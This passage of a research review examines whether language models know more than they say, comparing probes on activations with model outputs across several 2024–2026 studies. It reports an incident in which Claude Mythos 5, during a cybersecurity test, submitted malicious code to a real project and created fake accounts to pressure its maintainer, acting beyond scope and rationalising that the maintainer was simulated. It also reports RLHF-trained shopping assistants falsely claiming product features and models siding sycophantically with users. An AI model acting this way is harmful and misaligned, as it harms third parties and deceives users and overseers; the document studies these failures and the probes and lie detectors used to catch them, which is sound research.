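They used the model's outputs to score each candidate answer in three ways. Two scores used the probability of producing the answer, with and without an adjustment for length. For the third, they showed the model the question and a candidate answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and recorded the probability that it would reply "correct". They compared all three with a linear probe trained on other questions.

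The probe had a higher average $K$ than any output score for all three models on all four subjects. The average relative gap was 40%. If a model's outputs ranked 60% of pairs correctly, a 40% gap would mean that the probe ranked 84% correctly. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

Asking the model to check an answer always gave the best of the three output scores. It is also the main reason Llama's gap was so small, because Llama could recognise many correct answers that it was unlikely to produce. The size of the gap therefore depends on how hard researchers try to get the knowledge out through the outputs. A better checking prompt could shrink the gap, and a better probe could widen it. The formal definition requires a probe to beat every possible output score, but the study tried only three.

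For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The researchers then manually added the recorded answer to the candidates. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked this answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it. The share falls to 7.2% when counting only cases where the model also gave the answer a probability below 1%. Chance in the sampling can't explain many of these cases, because an answer with a probability of 0.3% would appear at least once in 1,000 samples about 95% of the time.

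These cases don't show that most of the models' errors concealed a known answer. The models' most likely answers were right 21.2% of the time on average. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised this to 23.7%. When the researchers made sure that the recorded answer was always among the candidates, the probe's first choice was right 32.0% of the time, so it still ranked a wrong answer first for about two-thirds of the questions. By this measure, the models did not know the answers to most of the questions they got wrong, or at least a linear probe could not find the knowledge.

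Gekhman and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, because these are the models that people use. Their results are good evidence that aligned models can have a gap, but without a base model they can't show whether alignment created, widened or narrowed it. The difference between Gemma and Llama doesn't settle this either, since the two differ in pre-training data and architecture as well as in post-training.

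Multiple-choice tests allow a similar comparison without sampling, because each question supplies its own candidates. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained two linear probes on the same activations, recorded just before the model answers. They trained a knowledge probe to predict the correct option and a prediction probe to predict the option the model would choose. The prediction probe was often over 90% accurate, so the activations carried information about the model's upcoming choice as well as the correct answer.

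Their main results come from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Park and colleagues call the unmodified versions of these "base" models, but both are instruction-tuned. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly on five of their eleven tests:

| Test | Qwen's answers | Probe on Qwen | Llama's answers | Probe on Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 58.8 | 80.1 | 56.7 | 76.3 |
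| BBQ-Age (age stereotypes) | 83.2 | 92.5 | 59.9 | 89.1 |
| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 47.8 | 50.3 | 32.6 | 36.6 |
| MMLU STEM (science and mathematics exams) | 65.2 | 65.4 | 54.7 | 54.9 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 90.9 | 90.9 | 85.0 | 85.2 |

On ordinary exam questions, the probe did no better than the model. It did much better on questions that invite a popular mistake or a prejudiced answer. Either the pre-training or the alignment objective could explain this pattern, since both can favour such answers. Park and colleagues suspect that models tend to give a definite answer even when they should abstain, but these measurements don't test that explanation.

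The exam questions showed no gap, while *Inside-Out* found one on questions that were also plain and factual. However, Gekhman and colleagues' models had to produce an obscure name, whereas a multiple-choice question includes the right answer. Their checking prompt also included the answer, and it recovered part of the hidden knowledge. Some of the gap in *Inside-Out* may therefore reflect difficulty recalling names, which need not have anything to do with how people rate answers.

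The gap on TruthfulQA was smaller in a larger model. The probe beat the model's answers by 22 percentage points for Qwen3 4B and by 14 for Qwen3 14B. Both models are small by the standards of late 2026, and results from two sizes in one family are weak evidence for predicting the gap in a frontier model.

Park and colleagues also measured the angle between the two probes' directions. One might expect a small angle if the network computed its choice directly from its information about the correct answer. On three tests where the knowledge probe and the model often disagreed, the angle averaged 60 to 80 degrees in the middle layers and nearly 90 degrees in the later ones. Random directions in a space of this size are also nearly at right angles, so the two directions had little in common in the later layers. The activations projected onto them were still more similar than random projections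 would be. These results are consistent with a fact reaching the last layer without affecting the answer, but only interventions on the directions can confirm that this happens.

### What a probe learns from its training examples

Researchers were probing models for truth before the pairwise definition was introduced. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a classifier on a model's activations to distinguish true statements from false ones. Burns and colleagues, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, searched without truth labels for a direction in the activations along which a statement and its negation get opposite values. Orgad and colleagues, in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that activations can indicate that an answer is wrong even as the model gives it, and used a probe to pick the best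 of 30 sampled answers.

Gekhman and colleagues point out that a probe trained on labelled answers may learn something other than which answers are right. One common approach, which Azaria and Mitchell used, pairs true answers with false ones that the researchers made up. A model usually gives made-up answers a low probability, so a probe can succeed by detecting improbable text. Orgad and colleagues instead labelled answers that the model had generated. The right answers tend to come from questions the model can answer and the wrong ones from questions it can't, so a probe can do well by detecting unfamiliar questions.

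To avoid both problems, Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe only on questions the model had answered correctly. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model at a setting that makes unlikely tokens more common. The design is sensible, but they did not check whether the older approaches would have given different results on their data.

Probes still have a more basic advantage, because researchers train them on hundreds or thousands of labelled examples of a task, while the model often has to answer from a short prompt. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the largest gaps between probe and model performance, and its control experiments suggest how much the training examples matter.

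The study is about what a user's request requires, not whether a statement is true. Each request has three labels, which record whether fulfilling it requires outside information, whether it requires processing such as arithmetic, and whether it changes anything in an external system. One test question describes a report titled "Current Stock" that lists 44 cables, then asks how many cables the report lists. The question already contains the answer, although the report's title suggests a need for live inventory data.

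Choo and colleagues trained probes on 1,600 labelled requests and tested them on 920 others. Across four instruction-tuned models, the probes got all three labels right 92.5% to 94.8% of the time. The researchers then gave the same models the definitions and four worked examples, and asked them to classify the requests in words. They classified only 54% to 69% correctly. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe was right and the model wrong on 29.6% of requests, and the reverse happened on 3.6%.

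They also trained three classifiers on the text of the same 1,600 requests, with no access to the four models. These scored 83% to 86%. A classifier that used only counts of words and word pairs was more accurate than any of the language models' own answers. Much of the gap between the models' answers and the probes may therefore come from learning the labels from 1,600 examples instead of four. For Llama, the text classifiers account for up to 18 of the gap's 26 percentage points.

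The results for individual labels support this reading. Llama was right about whether a request changes anything 98.0% of the time, and the probe was right 99.2% of the time. The gap was widest for whether a request needs outside information, where Llama was right 78.8% of the time and the probe 97.3%. That label depends partly on what the category designers assumed a language model would already know, and a probe can learn such assumptions from examples.

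The probes detected more than surface wording. On 220 requests with misleading cues like "Current Stock", they got all three labels right 58% to 62% of the time, compared with 36% to 39% for the text classifiers. This suggests that the activations contain information about what a request needs. The size of the gap is a much less reliable measure of how much of that information the models fail to express.

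The same doubt applies to Park and colleagues' result on stereotypes. In about half the BBQ questions, the text doesn't determine an answer, so "undetermined" is correct. Llama chose that option in only 13% to 27% of cases, while the probes chose it in 38% to 51%. A probe trained on labelled questions from this benchmark could learn that "undetermined" is often correct without learning much about what Llama knows. But the probes that Park and colleagues trained in the same way for the exam questions gained almost nothing, so training on labels doesn't always produce a gap.

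### Answers under pressure from a user

In the Mercury example, the user's opinion leads the model away from the true answer. In *The Hypocrisy Gap*, Shiromani, Chaudhury and Kunda (2026) tried to detect this kind of sycophancy by comparing activations from two situations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation vector as a much longer list of feature values, most of which are zero.

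To measure the hypocrisy gap, researchers first asked a model in neutral terms whether a claim was correct, and trained a linear probe on the resulting features to find a truth direction. They then told the model that the user believed a wrong answer, and asked it to explain in a few sentences whether the user was right before giving a verdict. They averaged the features over everything the model wrote and scored the explanation by how far this average lay along the truth direction. The hypocrisy gap is the score for the true claim under the neutral prompt minus the score for the explanation, with both on a common scale. A large gap should mean that the model recognised the truth under the neutral prompt but moved away from it when writing for the user.

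The test was whether this number could pick out the answers in which the model sided with the user. As a baseline, Shiromani and colleagues used the difference between the log-probabilities of the two verdicts before the model had written its explanation. The table gives the AUC for each method. The middle column uses the explanation score alone, with its sign reversed so that a low truth score predicts sycophancy:

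| Model | Hypocrisy gap | Explanation score alone, reversed | Output baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

The hypocrisy gap beat the baseline for all three instruction-tuned models, but only Gemma's result was strong, and the uncertainty interval for Qwen included 0.5 (chance). Shiromani and colleagues also separately analysed the cases in which the probe indicated that the model recognised the true claim. The AUCs for these cases were 0.74, 0.55 and 0.56, and the intervals for Qwen and Llama included 0.5.

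A bigger problem is that the explanation score, shown in the middle column, does better than the full hypocrisy gap for Gemma and Llama if its predictions are reversed. Its AUC was 0.24 for Gemma and 0.36 for Llama. An AUC far below 0.5 is as informative as one equally far above it, though Shiromani and colleagues describe the score as a poor predictor because it fell below 0.5. Adding the neutral measurement of what the model knew therefore made detection worse for both models. The method seems to work mainly by detecting that the model is writing something false. The text it averages over, which the baseline had no access to, includes the model's verdict.

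Shiromani and colleagues reached AUCs of 0.96 and 0.94 on two other models by fine-tuning the autoencoder on part of the sycophancy data. They describe the result as a specialised diagnostic tool, and it may be a useful one. But it does little to show whether the model knew the correct answer, because a tool can detect sycophantic answers well without measuring knowledge well.

The design also measures the model's knowledge with a neutral prompt, so it can't distinguish a model that still knew the right answer from one whose judgement the user had changed.

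### Asking the model separately

All these methods need access to activations, which outside researchers usually lack for commercial models. A simpler method is to ask the same model again in a different setting. If an assistant agrees with a user that Mercury is the hottest planet, the user can open a new conversation and ask which planet is the hottest without suggesting an answer. Gekhman and colleagues' checking prompt works on a similar principle. Asking again only compares outputs, so it doesn't measure internal knowledge as a probe would, but it can show that a model is able to give an answer in one setting that it doesn't give in another.

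The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used this method after a serious incident in July 2026. During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project outside the test and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 acted beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 test runs.

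Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in a simulation with no internet access. During long tasks, the model relies on a summary of its earlier work. They took the summary from just before the model submitted the code and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then gave the model each edited summary and either let it continue the task or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

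With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to say more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still went ahead with the attack in each of 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack under conditions in which they said, when asked, that it would harm a real person. The result depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. A single question is therefore an unreliable measure of what a model knows, much as a single checking prompt was in *Inside-Out*.

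A model that can work out that an action is harmful when asked may not have known this while carrying it out, because the question raises a consideration that might otherwise play no part in the task. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the runs with an attack contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the other runs, the model may never have considered such harm, or may have considered it without writing it down.

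Mythos 5's answers also changed over the course of the task. In the runs with all 16 additions, the researchers asked the model about the maintainer after every turn. The longer it had been working, the more often it said that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence didn't support this. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" because the unjustified conclusions always favoured continuing. If they are right, part of the gap between the model's first answer and its later actions came from a change in its judgement during the task. Probing the model's activations at each step might help show whether they changed along with its answers.

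Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training could have led to this behaviour in two ways. Alignment training may have carried over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, or training may have favoured reasoning that allows the model to finish its task. They had no detailed information about how Anthropic trained Mythos 5, and they did not run the replays on a version from before alignment. The replays therefore show a gap between what the model says and what it does, but not what caused it.

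## Ruling out simpler explanations for the gap

A model that answers YES to every claim may still give YES a higher score when the claim is true. A probe that separates true claims from false ones would then seem to have found hidden knowledge, even though the same information is already in the model's output scores.

### A model that always answers YES

Villuri and colleagues found a model that behaves this way. They gave it 600 short logical arguments, one for each combination of 30 proof patterns and 20 subjects. For each argument, the model read the premises and a candidate conclusion, then answered YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed. It judged 1,200 candidates in total, because each argument appeared once with its valid conclusion and once with a foil, an invalid conclusion that differs from the valid one by a single edit.

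Most foils reverse the meaning of a statement, but a few swap words within it. In one argument about software, the valid conclusion is that the application builds successfully and the module gets marked as tested. In the foil, the module builds successfully and the application gets marked as tested.

The aligned model Qwen3-0.6B answered YES all 1,200 times and so scored 50%. It also answered YES to 503 further foils generated by a rule-based program. Yet its logit margin between YES and NO ranked valid conclusions above foils with an AUC of 0.887. A linear probe on its activations reached an AUC of 0.964 when Villuri and colleagues tested it on proof patterns left out of the probe's training. The logit margin alone therefore achieved about five-sixths of the probe's improvement over chance, which is an AUC of 0.5.

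The model never answered NO because its margin was positive for every candidate. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, the threshold at which the reply changes. Four invented cases show how such an offset hides a good ranking:

| Conclusion | Logit margin for YES | Reply | Margin minus 3.0 | Corrected reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 3.9 | YES | 0.9 | YES |
| Valid | 3.2 | YES | 0.2 | YES |
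| Foil | 2.8 | YES | −0.2 | NO |
| Foil | 2.1 | YES | −0.9 | NO |

The margins have a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 0.65, so the mean is 4.6 standard deviations above zero. If the model can only choose between YES and NO, it gives YES a probability of 98% in the first case and 89% in the last. It gives YES a lower probability for the foils, but always above 50%, so it never rejects one. Subtracting 3.0 from every margin raises accuracy from 50% to 100%, while the AUC stays at 1 because the order of the margins doesn't change.

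The real margins of valid and invalid candidates overlap, so no single correction can fix every answer. Villuri and colleagues fitted the correction, which is one number, on 29 proof patterns and applied it to the thirtieth, repeating this for each pattern. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. They got the same result by setting the threshold at the median margin, which requires knowing that half the candidates are valid but not which ones. Both methods only move the threshold, so they can't have taught the model any logic.

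Adding four worked examples to the prompt had much the same effect. On the 1,120 candidates used for this comparison, the examples reduced the offset from 4.64 standard deviations to 0.01 and raised accuracy to 82%. The margin's AUC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. Letting the model write out its reasoning raised accuracy further, to 90%, about the same as the probe's. That doesn't show that the model already had the answer, because it may have worked it out while writing the reasoning.

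The size of the offset depends on the prompt. Villuri and colleagues tried 90 combinations of model, wording, answer labels and option order, using five models from three families. Accuracy fell steadily as the offset grew (rank correlation −0.93), while the quality of the ranking changed much less. A threshold fitted to one wording worked poorly on another with a very different offset.

The probe's advantage over the margin almost disappeared in larger models:

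| Measure | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of free replies | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when restricted to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUC of the logit margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's advantage, before rounding | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The 8B model's free replies were worse than the 4B model's for a different reason. In 113 of the 1,200 cases, its reply contained neither YES nor NO. Someone who counted only correct replies might have mistaken this for lost knowledge.

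The AUC advantage of 0.008 is barely distinguishable from zero, but a difference that small can still matter for the hardest cases. The probe correctly classified 63% of the 82 candidates that the 4B model got wrong.

A threshold explains less of the gap on some other reasoning tests. Yan, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, asked models to label conclusions true, false or unknown. On one set of logic problems, Qwen3.5-9B chose "unknown" 999 times out of 1,000. The researchers added a constant to its score for "true" and another to its score for "false", chosen so that the three labels came up equally often on separate problems. In one case where "true" was correct, the model had scored "true" at −5.89 and "unknown" at −3.49. The correction raised the score for "true" to −2.64, which made it the model's answer.

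Accuracy on the full set rose from 33% to 60%. Assigning the three labels at random in equal proportions would have left it at 33%, so the scores must have contained information about individual problems. But a probe scored 83%, so the constants closed only about half the gap. Some of the remaining gap may be knowledge that the output scores lack, and some may come from the labelled examples used to train the probe, which the correction did not use.

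### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues turn the comparison between probe and margin into a diagnosis for a model whose answers are at chance. It works as follows:

1. Measure the AUC of the logit margin. If it is high, the model is **miscalibrated**. The output scores separate right from wrong, and a better threshold or a few worked examples should repair the answers.
2. If the margin's AUC is near 0.5, train a probe and test it on new kinds of problem. If the probe's AUC is high, the knowledge is **concealed**. The activations separate right from wrong but the output scores do not, so moving the threshold won't help.
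3. If the probe's AUC is also low, the knowledge is **absent** as far as a linear probe can tell.

The procedure has no fixed cut-off for "high", and a model can fall between two categories. For example, Qwen3-0.6B was mostly miscalibrated on the logic task, but the probe's extra 0.076 suggests slight concealment as well.

Villuri and colleagues also needed a task where the method should find nothing. They described an ant that starts at the origin of a grid and makes a series of moves, and asked whether it ends at a given position. The false positions were the true endpoints of other paths, so spotting them required following the moves. A probe on activations from the candidate position alone scored exactly 0.500.

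The 0.6B model again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin's AUC was 0.538 and the probe's was 0.581, both close enough to chance to conclude that the knowledge is absent. On paths of two or three moves, the AUCs were 0.587 and 0.704. This gap of 0.118 is larger than the one on the logic task, so even for this model, the output scores sometimes miss a meaningful part of what a probe can find. The probe may add most when the model has only partly worked out the answer.

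Some failures fall outside the three categories. When Villuri and colleagues replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03 under one order of the options. The margin ranked almost every pair backwards, and changing the threshold cannot fix that.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, makes this a general objection to the threshold account. He asked models whether German texts came from a person or an AI. For newspaper articles, the aligned Qwen3 8B favoured "AI" more strongly for human-written texts than for AI-written ones, with an AUC of about 0.24. A uniform bias towards "human" would not have changed the AUC. Laubrock's models must have treated some features of human writing as signs of AI.

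### The offset exists before alignment

The failure in Qwen3-0.6B is what one would expect if training had raised the score of every YES answer by the same amount. This makes preference training a plausible cause, but the pattern alone doesn't establish it.

Villuri and colleagues found that the 0.6B base model already had an offset of 2.6 standard deviations. It answered YES nearly every time, although its margin ranked the conclusions with an AUC of 0.91. The 4B base model had almost no offset (−0.2 standard deviations) and was right 91.4% of the time. Preference training therefore did not create the offset in the 0.6B model or remove one from the 4B model.

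Alignment could still have made the small model's offset worse, since the offset was 4.6 in the aligned model and 2.6 in the base model. But the prompts differed, with the base model continuing a text and the aligned model answering in a chat. Using the base model's prompt for both doesn't solve the problem. It lowered the AUC of the aligned 0.6B model's margin to 0.60, so the prompt suited the base model much better.

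Yan and colleagues found a similar failure in newer base models. Qwen3.5-4B-Base scored at chance when they compared the probabilities it gave to possible answers, while a probe on its activations was 97% accurate on problems like those the probe was trained on. They suspect the bias starts with how often certain words appear in pre-training text, but they did not test this.

These results are strong evidence that a large gap in an aligned model need not come from alignment, but much weaker evidence about alignment in general. Villuri and colleagues' base-model comparison covers two models from one family, and their study uses only artificial problems in English and models of at most 8 billion parameters. No user in these problems states an opinion, and no rater has a reason to prefer a false answer. Alignment could still teach a model to agree with a user who wrongly says that Mercury is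 the hottest planet, even if it left the model's logic unchanged.

### Clues in the answer and the question

A probe can also do well by picking up features visible in the text. This is a particular risk when models write their own answers. When Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions to the logic arguments, probes on the activations seemed to predict which conclusions were correct. The researchers then trained a classifier on ten visible features of the answers, such as length and completeness. For the 4B model, this classifier had an AUC of 0.947 on new proof patterns, compared with 0.818 for the probe. The classifier did well because the models often failed by writing fragments, so incomplete answers were usually wrong.

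Faulty labels made the probes look better than they were. The researchers at first counted an answer as correct if it shared enough keywords with the right conclusion. Under that rule, 15.7% of answers were correct, but only 5.5% were when two stronger language models graded them strictly. Keyword overlap depends partly on an answer's length and wording, and activations contain information about both. A probe can therefore learn to predict these labels, even on new problems, without detecting whether the conclusion follows.

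Word choice can reveal just as much about whether a human or an AI wrote a text. In Laubrock's study, probes separated human from AI newspaper articles very well, but a classifier based on word frequencies did so almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.99. The probes show that the activations preserve these cues, but not that any model had identified who wrote the text. When he applied probes trained on newspaper articles to short chat messages, several tended to rank human messages as more AI-like than the AI ones, which suggests that they had learned the habits of one set of writers.

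A probe may also predict failure only because it detects that a question is hard. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested this by predicting one model's success from another model's activations. On full test sets, the other model's activations usually worked about as well as the model's own. The three models they compared tended to succeed and fail on the same questions, agreeing on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones.

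Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions but none in mathematics. Some of the signal on factual questions is therefore specific to the model, but such probes seem to detect mostly how hard the question is.

In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), activations from early in a model's reasoning added little to predictions across questions once the baseline included question difficulty. They could still distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question.

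### Truth, plausibility and obedience

A false statement often sounds wrong even to someone who hasn't seen the argument for it. Villuri and colleagues measured this by removing the premises from their logic problems. A probe still reached an AUC of 0.817 from the conclusion alone, compared with 0.962 when the model had read the premises. Without premises, the probe reached 0.933 on foils made by adding a negation, but only 0.592 on foils that swapped the roles of two things in a sentence. Including the premises raised the score on the swapped foils to 0.915. The model does seem to compute whether a conclusion follows, but a good part of the overall 0.962 comes from how plausible the conclusion sounds.

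The same doubt applies to studies of what a model "believes" while playing a character. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Darwin. They collected false statements that each figure would have accepted, such as the claim that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether. They then trained a probe on ordinary true and false statements and used it to score the historical ones, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

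Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on a character's answers made it play the part convincingly, but raised the scores of that character's false beliefs by only 0.05. When challenged, the model defended those beliefs 14% of the time. For comparison, Sturgeon and colleagues used bad medical advice to produce emergent misalignment, the spread of malicious behaviour seen earlier in the model trained on insecure code. The scores of statements that denied or excused historical atrocities rose by 0.28 in the resulting model, which defended 56% of the false statements in a wider test set. They conclude that role-play mostly changes what a model says, while emergent misalignment also changes what it represents as true.

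They acknowledge that their probe may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. The model was more likely to defend statements with higher probe scores, which supports the belief interpretation, but the correlation was weak (0.21). They also found that the direction separating beliefs a character would accept from those it would reject was almost at right angles to the truth direction. This rules out confusion between truth and what a character would accept, but it doesn't show that the probe measures truth, because the probe could still be tracking likelihood.

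von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, separated these possibilities experimentally. They built one test in which false answers were more likely than true ones, one in which a character privately held the false belief, and one in which only the false answer obeyed an instruction. In the last test, a prompt might ask for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer then appeared in round brackets and a wrong answer in square ones. Each of the eight earlier probes they examined failed at least one test.

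One of the eight, like Sturgeon and colleagues' probe, was trained on plain true and false statements. On Llama 3.3 70B, it had an AUC of 0.98 when truth conflicted with likelihood, but 0.62 when truth conflicted with the character's belief. When truth conflicted with the instruction, its AUC was 0.07, because it almost always gave the higher truth score to the wrong answer that followed the instruction. If Sturgeon and colleagues' probe had the same fault, it would probably exaggerate the truth scores of a character's beliefs, because stating them follows the instruction to play the character. That would make their finding that those scores barely rose more reliable.

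Better training data largely fixed the problem. von Klinski and colleagues added examples in which the prompt required a wrong answer, and the resulting probe passed all three tests. They then collected replies that Llama gave as an ordinary assistant and as a character, such as a flat-earther, and placed both sets after the character's instructions. The new probe separated the true replies from the false ones with an AUC of 0.976. The model's activations thus seem to represent the facts during role-play, at least for questions that it normally answers correctly. Other confusions may remain, since one earlier probe passed all three tests on another model but still failed on the role-play replies.

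### Which published gaps these explanations could account for

Gekhman and colleagues ranked answers to the same question against each other, so neither a misplaced threshold nor question difficulty can explain the 40% average gap they found. Asking the model to check each answer, the nearest equivalent to Villuri and colleagues' margin, didn't close the gap either.

Bad labels are also unlikely to explain the gap, because the judge was checked by hand. Simple text matching would have recognised only about 19% to 40% of the correct answers, depending on the subject. The probe could still have learned from its training pairs which kinds of names tend to be right. A classifier that sees only the question and the candidate answer would be a good test of this possibility.

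A sizeable gap remains on these questions, but almost none remains for an 8B model on the logic task. The logic problems supply everything needed for the answer, whereas these questions require a model to recall facts such as who manufactured a bus. Output scores may be a better guide to how well a model reasons about a text than to which obscure facts it knows.

Difficulty and visible clues could more easily explain the results of earlier studies that judged a model's own answers one at a time, such as much of the work by Orgad and colleagues. Villuri and colleagues' results don't refute those studies, though. Small models often leave logical conclusions unfinished, which is a visible clue, but a one-name answer offers fewer such clues. Difficulty also can't explain how Orgad and colleagues' probe picked the best of 30 answers to the same question.

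Of the multiple-choice results from Park and colleagues, the one on stereotypes looks most like a threshold problem. Llama chose "undetermined" much less often than it should have, and adding a constant to that option's score might correct many of its answers. The result on common misconceptions is harder to explain this way, because the tempting wrong answer differs for every question.

A researcher studying the assistant that agrees Mercury is the hottest planet could start with its output scores. She would keep the user's remark in the prompt, ask separately whether Mercury is the hottest planet and whether Venus is, and compare how far YES outscores NO for each question. If the margin is larger for Venus, the assistant's outputs already favour the right answer, even if it says YES to both.

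## Comparing answers before and after alignment

A gap between what a model knows and what it says could remain after all of these checks and still come from pre-training. To find out what alignment changed, researchers ask a base model and the aligned model trained from it the same questions. The models share the same architecture and pre-training, so a difference in their answers cannot be due to either. It could still be due to the prompt, because base models often respond poorly to a question on its own.

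Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, tested base and aligned models under several prompts. They asked Llama 2 7B contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark, and had GPT-4 rate the factual accuracy of the replies from 1 to 5. The base model scored 2.30 when the prompt contained only the question and two headings, and 3.64 when it also included instructions and three example exchanges. The aligned version, Llama 2 Chat, scored 4.26. A better prompt therefore closed about two-thirds of the gap that a comparison using the base model's lower score would attribute to alignment.

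A prompt can also favour the base model, so the safest design tests the aligned model twice, once in its own chat format and once with the base model's prompt. If its answers differ from the base model's in the same way both times, the format is unlikely to be the cause.

### A shopping assistant rewarded for pleasing customers

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether RLHF makes a model's claims depend less on the truth. Like DeVilling, they use "bullshit" in Frankfurt's sense, but they also ran experiments.

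In Liang and colleagues' main experiment, a language model works as an assistant for an online shop. The customer sees three products and their prices, but only the assistant sees a table of each product's features. The customer asks for a particular feature, such as a quick-start button on a microwave oven, at the lowest price. The researchers edited each of 1,200 scenarios into three versions, in which the cheapest product has the feature, lacks it, or has no information about it in the table. They chose the cheapest product because the customer most hopes it will have the feature, which makes an honest answer most disappointing. Another language model then read each reply and recorded what the assistant claimed about the feature.

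In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had already trained the assistants used in this experiment. The assistants' reward came from a simulated customer, played by Llama 3.1 70B, which read conversations with two shops' assistants and picked the more satisfying service. It did not see the feature tables or learn whether the product met its needs before choosing. In all ten scenarios used to check these choices, a majority of 30 people preferred the same shop as the simulated customer.

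The table shows how often the assistant built on Llama 3 8B claimed that the cheapest product had the feature:

| Feature in the assistant's table | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

In one scenario, the table didn't specify whether the cheapest microwave had a quick-start button. Before RLHF, the assistant told the customer this was unclear. Afterwards, it said all three microwaves had the button and recommended the cheapest. Llama 2 7B changed similarly, and its false claims rose from 18.8% to 70.9% when the feature was absent.

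The rise from 11.8% to 67.9% for features the table lists as absent is better evidence of a knowledge-behaviour gap than the result for unspecified features. The assistant has no information about an unspecified feature, but when it claims an absent one, it contradicts information it has. That information still came from the prompt, not from pre-training.

Liang and colleagues also measured the association between the table and the claims with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). It fell from 0.575 to 0.269. After RLHF, the assistant still denied the feature more often when it was absent (25.8% of cases) than when it was present (1.2%), so their conclusion that the model became largely indifferent to the truth is a little too strong.

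### What the Bullshit Index measures

Cramér's V compares claims with the facts. To compare claims with what the model itself "believes", Liang and colleagues defined a Bullshit Index:

$$\mathrm{BI} = 1 - |r|, \qquad r = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma_p}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

Each statement has a belief $p$, the probability the model gives to its being true, and a claim, which is either "true" or "false". The average belief is $\mu_1$ for statements the model claims are true and $\mu_0$ for those it claims are false. The beliefs have standard deviation $\sigma_p$, and $q$ is the share of statements the model claims are true. The ordinary correlation between beliefs and claims is $r$. An index near 0 means claims follow beliefs closely, and an index near 1 means they are unrelated.

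Suppose an assistant's beliefs that four products have a certain feature are 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. The index depends on which products it claims have the feature:

| Claims, in the same order | Correlation | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, no, no | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Yes, yes, yes, no | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Yes, no, no, yes | 0 | 1 |
| No, no, yes, yes | −0.99 | 0.01 |

An assistant that systematically lies has a low index, because its claims still depend on its beliefs. It can be recognized by the negative correlation between the two.

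The row with three yeses shows a weakness of the index. This assistant still claims the feature only for the products to which it assigns the highest probabilities, but its threshold for saying yes is lower. That alone raises the index from 0.01 to 0.34. The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF, and since the trained assistants said yes far more often, a lower threshold could account for much of the rise. A lower threshold would mislead customers just as a model whose claims don't depend on its beliefs would, but only the first fault is miscalibration as Villuri and colleagues use the word. Checking whether higher beliefs still went with more positive claims, for instance with an AUC, would help distinguish the two.

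Liang and colleagues inferred the model's beliefs from its output, not its activations. They asked the model whether the product had the feature, offered "yes" and "no" as numbered options, and took the probability of the first token of its answer. They acknowledge that such probabilities may not capture all of a model's uncertainty. The method compares two kinds of output, much as AISI did when it asked Mythos 5 separately about the attack. The question also has no option for "not specified", which is the right answer in a third of the scenarios.

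Liang and colleagues also report an index of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini on other scenarios. This doesn't show the effect of training, because there is no version from before alignment to compare it with. The correlation printed beside the index, −0.48, would give an index of 0.52 under their formula, so one number is probably a misprint.

### What the "before" model was

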